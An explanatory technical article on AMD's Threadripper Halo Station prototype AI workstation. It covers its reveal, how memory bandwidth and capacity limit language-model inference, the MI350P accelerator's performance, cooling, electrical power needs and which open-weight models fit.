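# AMD's Threadripper Halo Station: how the AI workstation works and how it compares with Nvidia's DGX Station

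## What AMD showed in Berlin, and the terms needed to follow it

The AMD Threadripper Halo Station is a prototype workstation, a desktop computer for demanding professional work, that runs very large AI models at a desk instead of in a data centre. Its liquid-cooled tower holds a 96-core processor and two accelerators, which are processors built for the matrix arithmetic of AI models. AMD, an American chip designer, has until now built accelerators of this class mainly for servers. The Halo Station's closest rival is the DGX Station, a deskside AI computer that uses chips from Nvidia, AMD's larger competitor, and is already on sale.

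### The keynote

AMD showed the Threadripper Halo Station on 4 September 2026 at IFA, the consumer electronics fair in Berlin. Jack Huynh, senior vice president and head of AMD's Computing and Graphics Group, gave the opening keynote, titled "The Era of Personal AI". The organiser's account, IFA Berlin's *IFA Opening Keynote 2026 by AMD* (2026), covers cancer research, new energy concepts and relief from repetitive office work, but does not mention the workstation. The reveal took less than three minutes, from 35:41 to 38:20 in the replay, according to StorageReview's *AMD Reveals Threadripper Halo Station* (2026). The workstation did fit the keynote's theme, because Huynh included computing on the user's own device among the categories that define personal AI. TechFinitive's *AMD announces we’re “entering the era of personal AI” at IFA 2026* (2026) quotes him as saying that personal AI "stays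 close to your data".

The tower on stage held two of AMD's Instinct MI350P accelerator cards, "with the path to four", Huynh said. Huynh called the tower "the most powerful workstation in the world" and said it could run AI models with more than a trillion parameters. The segment closed with the line "This is about as close as you can get to a personal supercomputer", which ITPro used as its headline (*This is about as close as you can get to a personal*, 2026).

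Huynh also gave a short demonstration, generating a 3D world and a flight simulator from a single prompt, according to Benton (2026) in *AMD unveils ‘personal super computer’ for new era of computing*. Benton does not name the model or say how long the generation took, so the demonstration gives little idea of how large a model the prototype can run, or how fast.

AMD has published no measurement of the machine to support either slogan, and StorageReview noted that the company had shown no benchmark data. On its product page, AMD (2026) backs its claims with two footnotes. One reports tests of the processor against an Intel workstation chip in programs such as renderers and video editors, with an Nvidia graphics card in the AMD computer. The other compares the specifications of the Halo Station and the DGX Station, and it counts four accelerators in AMD's machine, twice as many as Huynh had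 on stage. "Most powerful" may well be true on some measures, especially memory size, but for now readers have only specifications to judge it by.

### A prototype due in 2027

Benton wrote that AMD had "launched" the computer and would release it in early 2027. Kitson (2026), in *AMD introduces the Threadripper Halo Station AI supercomputer*, reported the same, but the article is so close to Benton's that it hardly counts as separate confirmation. AMD's own wording is more cautious. Its product page describes the Halo Station as "a prototype system" that the company was showing for the first time, and gives the release date only as "Coming in 2027".

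The show unit looked like a prototype too. StorageReview described a glass-sided enthusiast PC tower with a standard power supply and a custom coolant loop on each card. ServeTheHome judged that AMD had assembled it from components already on the market. This makes a 2027 date more believable than if the machine still needed new chips. It also means that the finished product may have a different case, cooling and power supply.

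AMD left out a good deal:

- It gave no price. Press estimates start at around $100,000.
- It gave no release date more exact than the year.
- It named no manufacturer. Tom's Hardware's *AMD unveils Threadripper Halo Station, an AI workstation packing 96 cores* reads the machine as a design that AMD's partners will build and ship, while StorageReview leaves open whether AMD will sell it directly.
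- It published no benchmarks.
- It said little about how the accelerators exchange data with one another, which matters a great deal once one model spans several cards.
- It did not settle the power supply, the storage or the operating system, all three of which ServeTheHome lists as still to be confirmed.

Most of these gaps remained three months later. On 5 December 2026, AMD was still advertising "Your Personal Supercomputer" on its IFA page without a price, a more exact date or a manufacturer. The same page promises a "new class of AI workstation experiences" from AMD and HP, which might suggest HP as a first manufacturer, but the item does not name the Halo Station. In October, *Meet the Next AMD Ryzen™ AI Halo* (Eng, 2026) presented a new version of the Ryzen AI Halo, a small desktop computer that shares part of the Halo Station's name but little of its hardware. AMD does not appear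 to have announced anything further about the Halo Station between September and early December.

### Who it is for

AMD names two groups of buyers. The first is individuals and small teams whose work suffers from limited cloud access or shared computers: AI researchers, model developers, engineers who run simulations, and creators who use large generative models. The second is organisations that must keep sensitive data and intellectual property on their own premises. Speed may matter less to them, since a slower on-site machine can still do work they would not send to a cloud provider.

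Benton points out that a price above €100,000 would suit corporate and institutional budgets, despite the word "personal" in the slogan. A small team sharing one machine seems a more likely customer than a single enthusiast.

AMD also emphasizes agents, which are AI programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a task over many steps. On its page, AMD describes running "hundreds of agents" locally and saving the money that would otherwise go to cloud services. Agents can be expensive to run in the cloud because providers bill by the token, a unit of text, and ITPro cites research by the firm Signal65 in which agents consumed up to fifteen times as many tokens as ordinary chatbot conversations. Whether one workstation can serve hundreds of agents at a useful speed depends on how language models use memory.

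### How a language model runs

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. The model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies it by large tables of numbers. The model then produces a score for every token that could come next. The software picks one of those tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

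The numbers in those tables are the model's weights, also called its parameters. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model runs. All of them must be in memory, so the amount of memory a model needs depends first on how many weights it has and how much space each one takes.

Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with a trillion weights takes 2,000 GB. Quantization rounds each weight so that it fits in fewer bits. At 8 bits the same model takes 1,000 GB, and at 4 bits it takes roughly 500 GB, the figure StorageReview uses for a model of this size. Rounding loses some precision, which usually does little harm at 8 bits. At 4 bits, the harm depends more on the model and the quantization method.

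Claims about how large a model a computer can run often assume 4 bits per parameter without saying so. Eng says the new Ryzen AI Halo, which has 192 GB of memory, can run models of up to 300 billion parameters. A model that size takes 150 GB at 4 bits, which fits, but 300 GB at 8 bits, which doesn't. Huynh's trillion parameters would take 500 GB at 4 bits. The two cards on stage have 288 GB between them, and the four-card version would have 576 GB. Huynh's claim therefore describes the four-card machine AMD plans to offer more than the one it showed, unless part of the model sits in slower memory.

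That slower memory is the system memory attached to the main processor. Accelerator memory is packaged with the accelerator. It is smaller and more expensive but has higher bandwidth, which is the number of bytes per second that a chip can read from or write to memory.

AMD promotes the Halo Station for training models as well as running them, but training needs far more memory. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per weight, because it stores corrections and running averages alongside the weight itself. That is 32 times the space of a 4-bit weight, so a machine that can run a trillion-parameter model can't necessarily train one.

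### Why memory sets the speed

To see what happens inside the chip, suppose a tiny layer takes in three numbers, 1, 2 and 3, and puts out two. Its six weights form two rows, (2, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 2). The first output is 1×2 + 2×1 + 3×1 = 7, and the second is 1×1 + 2×3 + 3×2 = 13. The calculation uses every weight exactly once, and leaving one out would give a wrong answer. For the next token, the layer takes in three different numbers but needs the same six weights again.

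The chip could keep six weights in its small internal stores, but a real model has billions, and only a tiny fraction of them would fit. The accelerator therefore has to fetch the weights from memory again for each new token.

For example, a model with 100 billion weights at 4 bits each takes up 50 GB. If an accelerator reads 1,000 GB per second, it needs 0.05 seconds to read the weights once, so the model can produce at most 20 tokens per second. (These are round numbers for illustration, not the specifications of any product.) Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token, or 200 billion operations for the whole model, and a chip that performs 500 trillion operations per second finishes them in 0.0004 seconds. Its arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time because the data has not yet arrived from memory. Doubling the memory bandwidth would double the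 limit on tokens per second, but doubling the chip's computing power would not produce text any faster.

As a formula:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The result is an upper limit that real programs don't reach, because memory rarely delivers its full rated bandwidth and other steps also take time.

Two common ways to reduce the bytes read per token are quantization and the mixture-of-experts design. In a mixture-of-experts model, the largest part of each layer consists of many separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. The weights used for a given token are called the active parameters. The rest must stay in memory because different experts may be selected for the next token.

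| Example model with 100 billion weights | Memory for weights | Read per token | Ceiling at 1,000 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights active, 16 bits | 200 GB | 200 GB | 5 tokens/s |
| All weights active, 4 bits | 50 GB | 50 GB | 20 tokens/s |
| Mixture of experts, 10 billion active, 4 bits | 50 GB | 5 GB | 200 tokens/s |

The last two models need the same amount of memory, but one has a speed limit ten times higher. Total weights determine whether a model fits in memory, while active weights and bandwidth largely determine how fast it generates text. A mixture-of-experts model therefore suits a machine with a lot of memory relative to its bandwidth. If it ran from system memory that reads 100 GB per second, the mixture-of-experts model would drop from 200 tokens per second to 20, which is still usable for many purposes, and the version with all weights active would run at 2.

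The example so far covers only decode, the phase in which the model produces the answer. Decode follows prefill, in which the model processes the prompt. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the accelerator can work on many tokens together and use each weight many times per read. For the 4-bit model with all weights active and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, reading the weights still takes 0.05 seconds, but the arithmetic is a thousand times larger than for one token and takes 0.4 seconds, so computing power becomes the limit. A user notices prefill as the wait before the first word and decode as the pace of the words after it. A machine can be good at one and mediocre at the other, so any figure for "tokens per second" needs a note on which phase it measures.

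Longer texts take up more memory and slow decode. For every token, each layer computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, which the model uses to refer back to that token when it processes later ones. The software saves these lists in the KV cache so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at each step. In a model with 60 layers, where each key and each value holds 1,024 two-byte numbers, one token adds about 0.25 MB to the cache and a text of 100,000 tokens adds about 25 GB. The accelerator also has to read the cache during decode. In the example, 25 GB of cache raises the data read per token from 50 GB to 75 GB and lowers the ceiling from 20 tokens per second to about 13. Many recent models use designs that shrink the cache considerably, so its size varies a lot between models.

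The cache matters for AMD's hundreds of agents because each agent needs its own cache for any text it does not share with the others. Ten agents with 100,000 separate tokens each would need 250 GB of cache in this example, five times as much memory as the weights. However, agents running at the same time can share the reading of the weights. In a technique called batching, the accelerator fetches each weight once and applies it to the current token of every agent. This raises the machine's total output, although no single agent gets its answer sooner. Mixture-of-experts models gain less from small batches because different agents' tokens tend to use different experts, so the accelerator has to read more of the model.

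## The processor, the accelerator cards and the power they need

The Halo Station splits the work of running a language model between two kinds of chip. The accelerators hold the model's weights and do nearly all of the arithmetic. The processor prepares the text, starts each round of calculation and runs the ordinary programs that agents use. At full load, the chips in a four-card machine would draw more power than a normal American wall socket can supply, so buyers may have to consider the building's wiring when choosing the number of cards.

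### The Threadripper PRO 9995WX

AMD's product page names the processor as the Threadripper PRO 9995WX, the largest in AMD's workstation range. Huynh mentioned only "96 cores of Threadripper Pro" on stage. The cores use AMD's Zen 5 design, and each can work on two streams of instructions at once. *AMD Threadripper Halo Station Packs 96 Zen 5 Cores & 576GB HBM3e* (Lilly, 2026) lists a base clock of 2.5 GHz, a maximum of 5.4 GHz and 480 MB of cache, the small, fast memory on the chip itself. Tom's Hardware gives the power rating as 350 W.

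The processor has eight memory channels. Each moves 8 bytes at a time, up to 6,400 million times per second, so together they move up to about 410 GB per second, roughly a tenth of the memory bandwidth of one accelerator card. The processor also provides 128 lanes of PCIe 5.0, the standard connection for cards in a computer. Each accelerator card takes 16 lanes, so four cards use 64 and leave 64 for storage drives and network cards. Ordinary desktop processors have too few lanes to connect two such cards at full speed, which helps explain why AMD chose a Threadripper.

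The processor first loads the model by reading the weights from a drive and copying them into accelerator memory. A drive with a four-lane PCIe 5.0 connection can supply at most about 16 GB per second, so a 500 GB model takes at least half a minute to load from a single drive. The weights then stay in accelerator memory while the processor handles requests.

In *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference*, Chung, Jia and colleagues (2026) describe how the processor then converts the incoming text into tokens, decides which requests the accelerators should handle together, and launches kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on the accelerators. The processor has to step in at least once for every token the model generates, for example to check whether the answer is complete.

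If the processor is late preparing the next step, the accelerators sit idle. The delay is worse when a model spans several cards, because they all wait for the slowest one whenever they exchange results. *Blink* (2026) cites profiling in which scheduling on the processor took up to half of the total response time on fast accelerators. Newer serving software hides much of this delay by preparing the next step while the accelerators are still working on the current one.

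Long agent sessions give the processor more work. At each step, an agent sends its entire history back to the model, plus perhaps a few hundred new tokens. The accelerators can reuse the KV cache for more than 95% of that text, but in common serving software the processor must tokenize all of the text again before it can check the cache. Chung and colleagues found that tokenizing took up to about 80% of the wait for the first token when the texts were long and many requests ran at once.

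The same team also tested what happens when cores run short. They kept servers with four or eight Nvidia accelerators busy with long requests and timed how long an extra request waited for its first token. With five cores for four accelerators, or nine for eight, some requests timed out after 200 seconds. In the other cases, having plenty of cores cut the wait by a factor of 1.47 to 7.11. The largest allocation tested was eight cores per accelerator. The Halo Station would have 24 per accelerator with four cards and 48 with two, so running the model alone is unlikely to use up its processor cores.

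When an agent's tools compile code, run tests or search a large database, the work happens on the processor. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) found that tools took up to 88% of the total time in workloads that rely on them heavily. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) points out that better scheduling does not shorten an individual step, because the step's duration depends on how fast the processor can run it. A single agent therefore benefits from the 9995WX's high maximum clock speed, while hundreds of agents need its many cores. AMD's published processor tests did not involve agents, so they don't show how many the chip can handle.

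### The Instinct MI350P

AMD announced the prototype's accelerator card, the Instinct MI350P, on 7 May 2026 as a product for companies that want to run AI in servers they already own. AMD's other current Instinct accelerators are modules for purpose-built servers that hold eight of them. The MI350P is the first Instinct card since the MI210 of 2022 to plug into a standard PCIe slot, according to StorageReview's *AMD Instinct MI350P*. Without this card, AMD would have had to design a special circuit board to put a current Instinct chip in a workstation.

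AMD makes its large accelerators from several pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. In the MI350X, the larger module from which the MI350P derives, two base dies handle memory and outside connections, and each carries four compute dies. The MI350P has one base die and four compute dies. AMD builds a smaller chip for it from the same kinds of die, instead of salvaging MI350X chips that failed their tests, which is what ServeTheHome's *AMD Intros Instinct MI350P Accelerator* had at first assumed.

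Each compute die has 32 compute units, for a total of 128. A compute unit contains four matrix cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers in a single operation, and vector units, which handle most of the other arithmetic. The owner can split a card into up to four parts, each with one compute die and 36 GB of memory, so a team could run several small models at the same time.

The memory consists of four 36 GB stacks of HBM3E next to the compute dies. HBM3E is fast because its connection is very wide. Its 4,096 data lines each carry 8 billion bits per second, for a total of about 4,000 GB per second. The Threadripper's eight memory channels have only 512 data lines in total, and each line is somewhat slower. But such a wide connection works only over very short distances, so the memory has to sit in the same package as the chip, and a buyer cannot add more later.

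| | MI350P | MI350X |
|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 4 | 8 |
| Compute units | 128 | 256 |
| Accelerator memory | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Shared on-chip cache | 128 MB | 256 MB |
| Peak speed with 4-bit numbers | 4,600 TFLOPS | 9,200 TFLOPS |
| Maximum board power | 600 W | 1,000 W |
| Direct links to other accelerators | None | 7 |

The MI350P's power limit is more than half that of the MI350X because AMD uses all of the 600 W that the PCIe standard allows a card. The smaller chip therefore has slightly more power for its size, at about 4.7 W per compute unit compared with 3.9 W in the MI350X. The lack of direct links between cards is a bigger sacrifice, since MI350P cards can exchange data only over PCIe.

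AMD's specifications list Linux as the card's only operating system. They also give a peak speed of 36 TFLOPS for calculations with 64-bit numbers, which are much more precise than language models need but useful for scientific and engineering simulations.

### Number formats and peak speed

The card's calculation speed depends on the number format. AI chips mostly use a binary form of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, several hold the exponent, which sets the number's rough size, and the rest hold its digits. BF16 and FP16 both take 16 bits, but BF16 uses more of them for the exponent, so it covers a wider range with less precision. FP8 takes 8 bits. A common version has four exponent bits and three digit bits, so its largest value is 448 and it has only eight possible values between one power of two and the next.

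Four bits can form only 16 patterns, too few to cover the range of weights in a model, so the MXFP4 format gives each block of neighbouring numbers a shared scale factor. The patterns stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. If a block contains the weights 0.012, −0.030 and 0.047, and its scale is 1/128, dividing by the scale gives 1.54, −3.84 and 6.02, which round to 1.5, −4 and 6. Multiplying these by the scale gives 0.0117, −0.0313 and 0.0469, with errors from under 1% to about 4%. MXFP6 and MXFP8 also use shared scales, with 6 and 8 bits per number.

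Smaller numbers allow more calculations per clock cycle. AMD's peak figures imply 4,096 operations per compute unit per cycle in BF16, 8,192 in FP8 and 16,384 in MXFP4. At the card's maximum clock of 2.2 GHz, the MXFP4 peak is:

128 compute units × 16,384 operations × 2.2 billion cycles per second ≈ 4,600 TFLOPS

Some published figures for the card are double the peak speeds that apply to most models. Tom's Hardware's *AMD announces MI350P PCIe AI accelerator card with 144GB of HBM3E* lists 4,600 TFLOPS for FP8 and 2,300 for FP16. Those are AMD's rates with "structured sparsity", which lets the chip skip weights that are zero in a fixed pattern. For a model without such a pattern, the peaks are 2,300 TFLOPS for FP8 and 1,150 for FP16.

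### Why the card delivers less than its peak

AMD also published a set of lower figures, which it calls delivered performance. StorageReview reproduces them:

| Measure | Peak | Delivered | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1,150 TFLOPS | 713 TFLOPS | 62% |
| FP16 | 1,150 TFLOPS | 672 TFLOPS | 58% |
| FP8 | 2,300 TFLOPS | 1,529 TFLOPS | 66% |
| MXFP8 | 2,300 TFLOPS | 1,327 TFLOPS | 58% |
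| MXFP6 | 4,600 TFLOPS | 1,804 TFLOPS | 39% |
| MXFP4 | 4,600 TFLOPS | 2,299 TFLOPS | 50% |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | 90% |

Moving from FP8 to MXFP4 doubles the peak but raises the delivered speed by only half. ServeTheHome welcomed the disclosure, which AMD had not made for the MI350X. However, the delivered speeds are provisional. A footnote to AMD's launch announcement (2026) describes the performance numbers as preliminary estimates based on engineering projections or early measurements as of April 2026.

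AMD does not explain how it arrived at the figures. In *Posts by Evan Masters*, on AMD's developer blog, Masters describes two ways to measure sustained speed. Engineers can try many sizes of matrix multiplication and report the highest rate the chip reaches, or they can report the average over a fixed set of sizes chosen in advance. The first method usually gives a higher figure, and AMD has not said whether it used either one for its delivered figures.

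StorageReview attributes the gap to electrical and memory limits within the 600 W budget, and research on related AMD chips makes the electrical part plausible. A peak figure assumes that the chip always runs at its maximum clock speed, but under heavy matrix arithmetic a chip can reach its power limit first and have to slow down. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) timed matrix instructions on two older generations of AMD accelerator. Once adjusted for the actual clock speed, the results matched the datasheets to within 0.05%, so a lower clock speed accounted for any shortfall in those instructions.

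Anthony, Bikshandi and colleagues (2026), in *ZYFA*, found that the MI355X, a faster relative of the MI350X, also lowered its clock within seconds of sustained work. How far the clock fell depended on the data, because a bit draws current each time it flips between 0 and 1. The same chip can therefore run at a different speed in a test with random numbers than it does with a real model.

A lower clock speed is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The clock would have to drop from 2.2 GHz to about 1.5 GHz to account for the FP8 figure, to 1.1 GHz for MXFP4 and to below 0.9 GHz for MXFP6. The matrix cores probably also spend time waiting for data. MXFP6 fits this explanation because it achieves the lowest share of its peak and needs 50% more data per calculation than MXFP4, which has the same peak.

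A running model can fall further below the peak than a plain matrix multiplication does, for example during attention, the step that uses the KV cache. Anthony and colleagues found that, on texts of 32,000 tokens, AMD's own software reached 39% of the MI355X's peak in FP8 and 49% in BF16. Part of attention runs on the vector units, which are no faster in FP8, and this left the matrix cores idle for almost a third of the time. The team's rewritten software ran 1.16 to 1.76 times as fast on data from real models, so AMD may be able to close some of the gap with better software.

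The gap between peak and delivered computing speed affects prefill much more than decode. For a model with 100 billion weights, all of them active, and a prompt of 100,000 tokens, one card would need 4.3 seconds to process the prompt at its MXFP4 peak and 8.7 seconds at its delivered speed, ignoring attention. Decode is limited by memory bandwidth, which AMD estimates should reach 90% of its peak.

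### From server airflow to liquid cooling

AMD designed the MI350P for air-cooled servers. The card has no fan, so the server's fans force air through a heatsink that runs the length of the card. Those fans can be very loud, which is acceptable in a server room but not beside a desk. Quiet fans in an ordinary tower would struggle to push enough air through two such cards.

The prototype therefore uses liquid cooling, in which a pump moves liquid from a metal plate on the chip to a radiator. The radiator's fans can be larger and slower than a server's, so they make less noise. Huynh said AMD chose liquid cooling "because we want all that power to stay super quiet". StorageReview saw custom loops on the cards, while heise online's *AMD packt seine Instinct MI350P mit Wasserkühlung in eine Workstation* (2026) describes compact water coolers. TechSpot's *AMD's new workstation pairs a 96-core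 Threadripper with 576GB of GPU memory* (2026) reports that the processor has separate liquid cooling.

AMD has not published a noise measurement. The prototype also gives little indication of how quiet a four-card version would be, because it would have to remove 77% more heat, perhaps from the same size of case. On its product page, AMD calls the accelerators "Instinct-class", so it may be planning a special workstation version of the card, although the specifications there are based on the MI350P.

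Liquid cooling might make the cards slightly faster as well as quieter. A hot chip leaks more current, which leaves less of its power limit for useful work, as Scrbak explains in slides on AMD accelerators. AMD's brochure for the MI355X also credits liquid cooling with higher clock speeds, but that chip can draw up to 1,400 W, while the MI350P is limited to 600 W. Scrbak links temperature to a daily variation of 1 to 2% in processing speed for Meta's Llama 3 model, so any gain in the Halo Station is likely to be small.

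Nearly all the electricity the machine uses ends up as heat in the room. At full load, a two-card machine warms an office about as much as a 1,500 W electric heater. A four-card machine would give off almost as much heat as two of these heaters, and a small room would probably need air conditioning.

### What a wall socket can supply

With two cards, the main chips can draw 2 × 600 W + 350 W = 1,550 W. Four cards raise the total to 2,750 W. AMD also offers a 450 W mode per card for servers with less power or cooling, which would lower the four-card total to 2,150 W.

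The whole machine needs more power than the processor and cards alone, because memory, drives, pumps and fans use power too, and the power supply loses some as heat. AMD has not published a power requirement, so the right-hand column below is a rough estimate. It assumes 150 W for the other parts and a power supply that is 92% efficient.

| Configuration | Main chips | Estimated draw at the socket |
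|---|---|---|
| Two cards at 450 W | 1,250 W | 1,520 W |
| Two cards at 600 W | 1,550 W | 1,850 W |
| Four cards at 450 W | 2,150 W | 2,500 W |
| Four cards at 600 W | 2,750 W | 3,150 W |

A circuit's maximum power is its voltage multiplied by its maximum current. In the United States, the usual rule is that a load lasting three hours or more should take no more than 80% of that maximum, to keep wires and breakers from overheating. A workstation running an agent overnight counts as such a load. Rules elsewhere differ, but the same margin is sensible for a 230 V household socket that carries a heavy load for hours.

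| Circuit | Maximum | With the 80% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 120 V, 15 A (common in US homes and offices) | 1,800 W | 1,440 W |
| 120 V, 20 A | 2,400 W | 1,920 W |
| 230 V, 13 A (British plug) | 2,990 W | 2,390 W |
| 230 V, 16 A (common in continental Europe) | 3,680 W | 2,940 W |
| 240 V, 20 A (special US circuit) | 4,800 W | 3,840 W |

A two-card machine running at full power draws too much for continuous use on a 15 A American circuit, even before counting losses. Limiting the cards to 450 W brings the draw close to the circuit's limit, but by this estimate it would still be slightly over. A 20 A circuit can carry the machine at full power with about 70 W to spare, which is not enough to add a large monitor.

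Four cards would draw too much power for either 120 V circuit, even in the 450 W mode. An American buyer would need a 240 V circuit, the kind that homes use for clothes dryers, and might have to pay an electrician to install one near the desk. In continental Europe, a 16 A socket could comfortably carry four cards at 450 W. At full power the machine would stay under the socket's maximum but exceed 80% of it, so a dedicated circuit with a heavier connector would be safer. A British plug could not supply four cards at full power.

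These figures assume that every chip reaches its limit at the same time. In practice the draw will often be lower, especially when a single user is waiting for an answer and the matrix cores are mostly idle. Long prompts, large batches and training use more power, and tools run by AI agents can keep the processor busy at the same time as the accelerators. The power supply also has to handle brief peaks. Scrbak's slides show power on an older AMD accelerator swinging within milliseconds, too quickly to appear in an average.

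The show unit uses an ATX power supply, the desktop type. On a 120 V socket, these typically provide no more than about 1,600 W, but two cards, the processor and the other parts might together need 1,700 W. Berlin's 230 V sockets allow larger supplies. A four-card machine would need about 2,900 W of output plus some reserve, so its maker would probably have to fit two power supplies or a server model. Each card can draw up to 50 A at 12 V, most of it through a single connector, so the cables inside the case also need care.

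Selling the four-card version in the 450 W mode would make the wiring, cooling and power supply easier to manage. AMD has not published how much slower the card runs in that mode. Prefill would probably slow down more than decode.

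## Memory: which models fit

The number of cards also determines which models the machine can run at full speed. Two MI350P cards hold 288 GB of accelerator memory, and four hold 576 GB. The processor can add up to 2 TB of system memory, presumably as eight 256 GB modules, one on each of its channels. Together, accelerator and system memory can hold the largest open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Far fewer models fit in accelerator memory alone, and the best-known model with a trillion parameters, the size Huynh promised, is slightly too large.

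### What "2.6TB" adds together

AMD advertises "up to 2.6TB of combined memory" and up to 16.4 TB/s of total bandwidth. Both figures are sums over the two kinds of memory:

capacity: 4 cards × 144 GB + 2,000 GB = 2,576 GB

bandwidth: 4 cards × 4,000 GB/s + 410 GB/s = 16,410 GB/s

System memory supplies 78% of the capacity but only 2.5% of the bandwidth. The four cards can read all their own memory in 0.036 seconds, while the processor needs almost five seconds to read 2 TB of system memory. No program can therefore read the full 2.6 TB at the combined rate of 16.4 TB/s. The accelerators can reach system memory only over PCIe, which is even slower than the processor's own access, so a model that keeps many of its weights there generates text much more slowly.

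Even the 576 GB is split across four cards. Each card reads only its own 144 GB at full speed, so the software has to divide the model into parts that each fit on one card.

The 2 TB is also a maximum, and a buyer would have to pay for that much memory. AMD used a computer with 512 GB for its processor tests.

### The capacity rule

A model fits if the memory is larger than this sum:

memory needed = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8 + KV cache + working space

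Working space, which holds intermediate results and the buffers through which cards exchange data, is easy to underestimate. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a setup guide from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, adds 20% to the size of the weights as a rule of thumb. The guide also describes a failed attempt to run that model on two of AMD's older MI300X accelerators. The weights took up about three quarters of each card's memory, but vLLM failed to start because it needed another 13.5 GB before there was any room for a KV cache.

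The number of bits per weight needs care too, because "4-bit" models take more than 4 bits. StorageReview's estimate of 500 GB for a trillion parameters assumes exactly 4. In the MXFP4 format, each block of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale factor, a layout that Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4 Flash REAP152 FP4* lists for DeepSeek's models. The scale adds 8 ÷ 32 = 0.25 bits to each weight:

1 trillion × 4.25 bits ÷ 8 = 531 GB

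That would still leave 45 GB of the advertised 576 GB. But developers usually store only the experts, which make up most of the weights, in 4 bits and keep more sensitive parts such as attention at 8 or 16 bits.

### Testing the trillion-parameter claim

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a good test because it has 1.03 trillion parameters and was trained to run with 4-bit experts. The guide *Kimi K2.6* from Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, lists the lossless version at 595 GB, or 4.6 bits per weight. A 584 GB version predicts text almost equally well, but both are larger than 576 GB.

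The comparison is closer than it looks, because the two figures probably use different units. File sizes are usually given in gigabytes (GB) of a billion bytes. Memory makers build chips in powers of two, and their "GB" often means a gibibyte (GiB), which is 7.4% larger. AMD markets the MI355X as having 288 GB, but its technical documentation lists 288 GiB. If the MI350P follows the same convention, four cards hold 576 GiB, or about 618 GB in file units.

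In that case the weights of Kimi K2.6 would fit with 23 GB to spare, or about 6 GB per card. The KV cache would then have to go into those 6 GB. Kimi uses a compressed cache design taken from an earlier DeepSeek model, which stores 576 numbers per layer for each token (the match with 576 GB is a coincidence). Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6 RAM GGUF* lists 61 layers, so with two bytes per number:

cache per token = 61 layers × 576 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 70,000 bytes

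Serving software normally keeps a full copy of this kind of cache on every card. Six gigabytes would hold about 84,000 tokens, a third of the longest text the model accepts, but leave no working space. Storing the cache in 8 bits would double the number of tokens but still leave no working space. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* recommends about 640 GB of accelerator memory, more than four MI350P cards have in either unit.

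Huynh's claim therefore holds only if part of the model sits in system memory. For Kimi K2.6, that part could be fairly small, about 80 GB of weights or an eighth of the model, if the software leaves 10% of each card's memory unused and sets aside another 10 GB per card for the cache and working space. Under the same assumptions, and at 4.6 bits per weight, four cards can hold a model of about 900 billion parameters without using system memory, and two cards can hold about 450 billion.

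Stronger compression would also make Kimi K2.6 fit, at lower quality. Unsloth's 2-bit version takes 340 GB, but its perplexity rises substantially, from 1.84 to 2.41. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Some developers delete experts instead, which may be worse. In the Hugging Face comparison for DeepSeek V4 Flash, a 2-bit version with all its experts scored well above both versions with some removed.

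### The current open-weight models

The table below covers some of the largest and most capable open-weight models available in late November 2026. Most of the parameter counts come from Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* and its Chinese-language counterpart, *开放权重模型比较*. Sizes marked "≈" are estimates at 4.6 bits per weight and assume that someone publishes a good 4-bit version.

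| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Size at about 4 bits | Fits in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 120 billion | 12 billion | ≈70 GB | Two cards |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 180 billion | 6 billion | ≈105 GB | Two cards |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 162 GB | Two cards |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 18 billion | ≈185 GB | Two cards |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 428 billion | 23 billion | ≈245 GB | Two cards, narrowly |
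| Tencent Hy4 | 774 billion | 50 billion | ≈445 GB | Four cards |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 465 GB | Four cards |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 748 billion | 16 billion | 511 GB | Four cards, with its lookup tables in system memory |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1 trillion | 42 billion | ≈575 GB | Offloading only |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1.03 trillion | 32 billion | 595 GB | Offloading only |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.1 trillion | 52 billion | ≈630 GB | Offloading only |
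| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | ≈920 GB | Offloading only |
| Qwen3.8 2.4T | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | ≈1,380 GB | Offloading only |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,560 GB | Offloading only |

All the models in the table use the mixture-of-experts design, so many of them could produce text at a usable speed if they fit.

Even without room for a trillion parameters, the workstation should run several models that score close to the best on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an update of Kimi K3 with the same number of parameters, ranks first with 341 points. Hy4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 follow with 327, 324 and 323, and all three should run on four cards. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which fits in two, scores 320, slightly above the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen. Kimi K3.1 Pro is still well ahead on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, where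 it scores 46 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 33.

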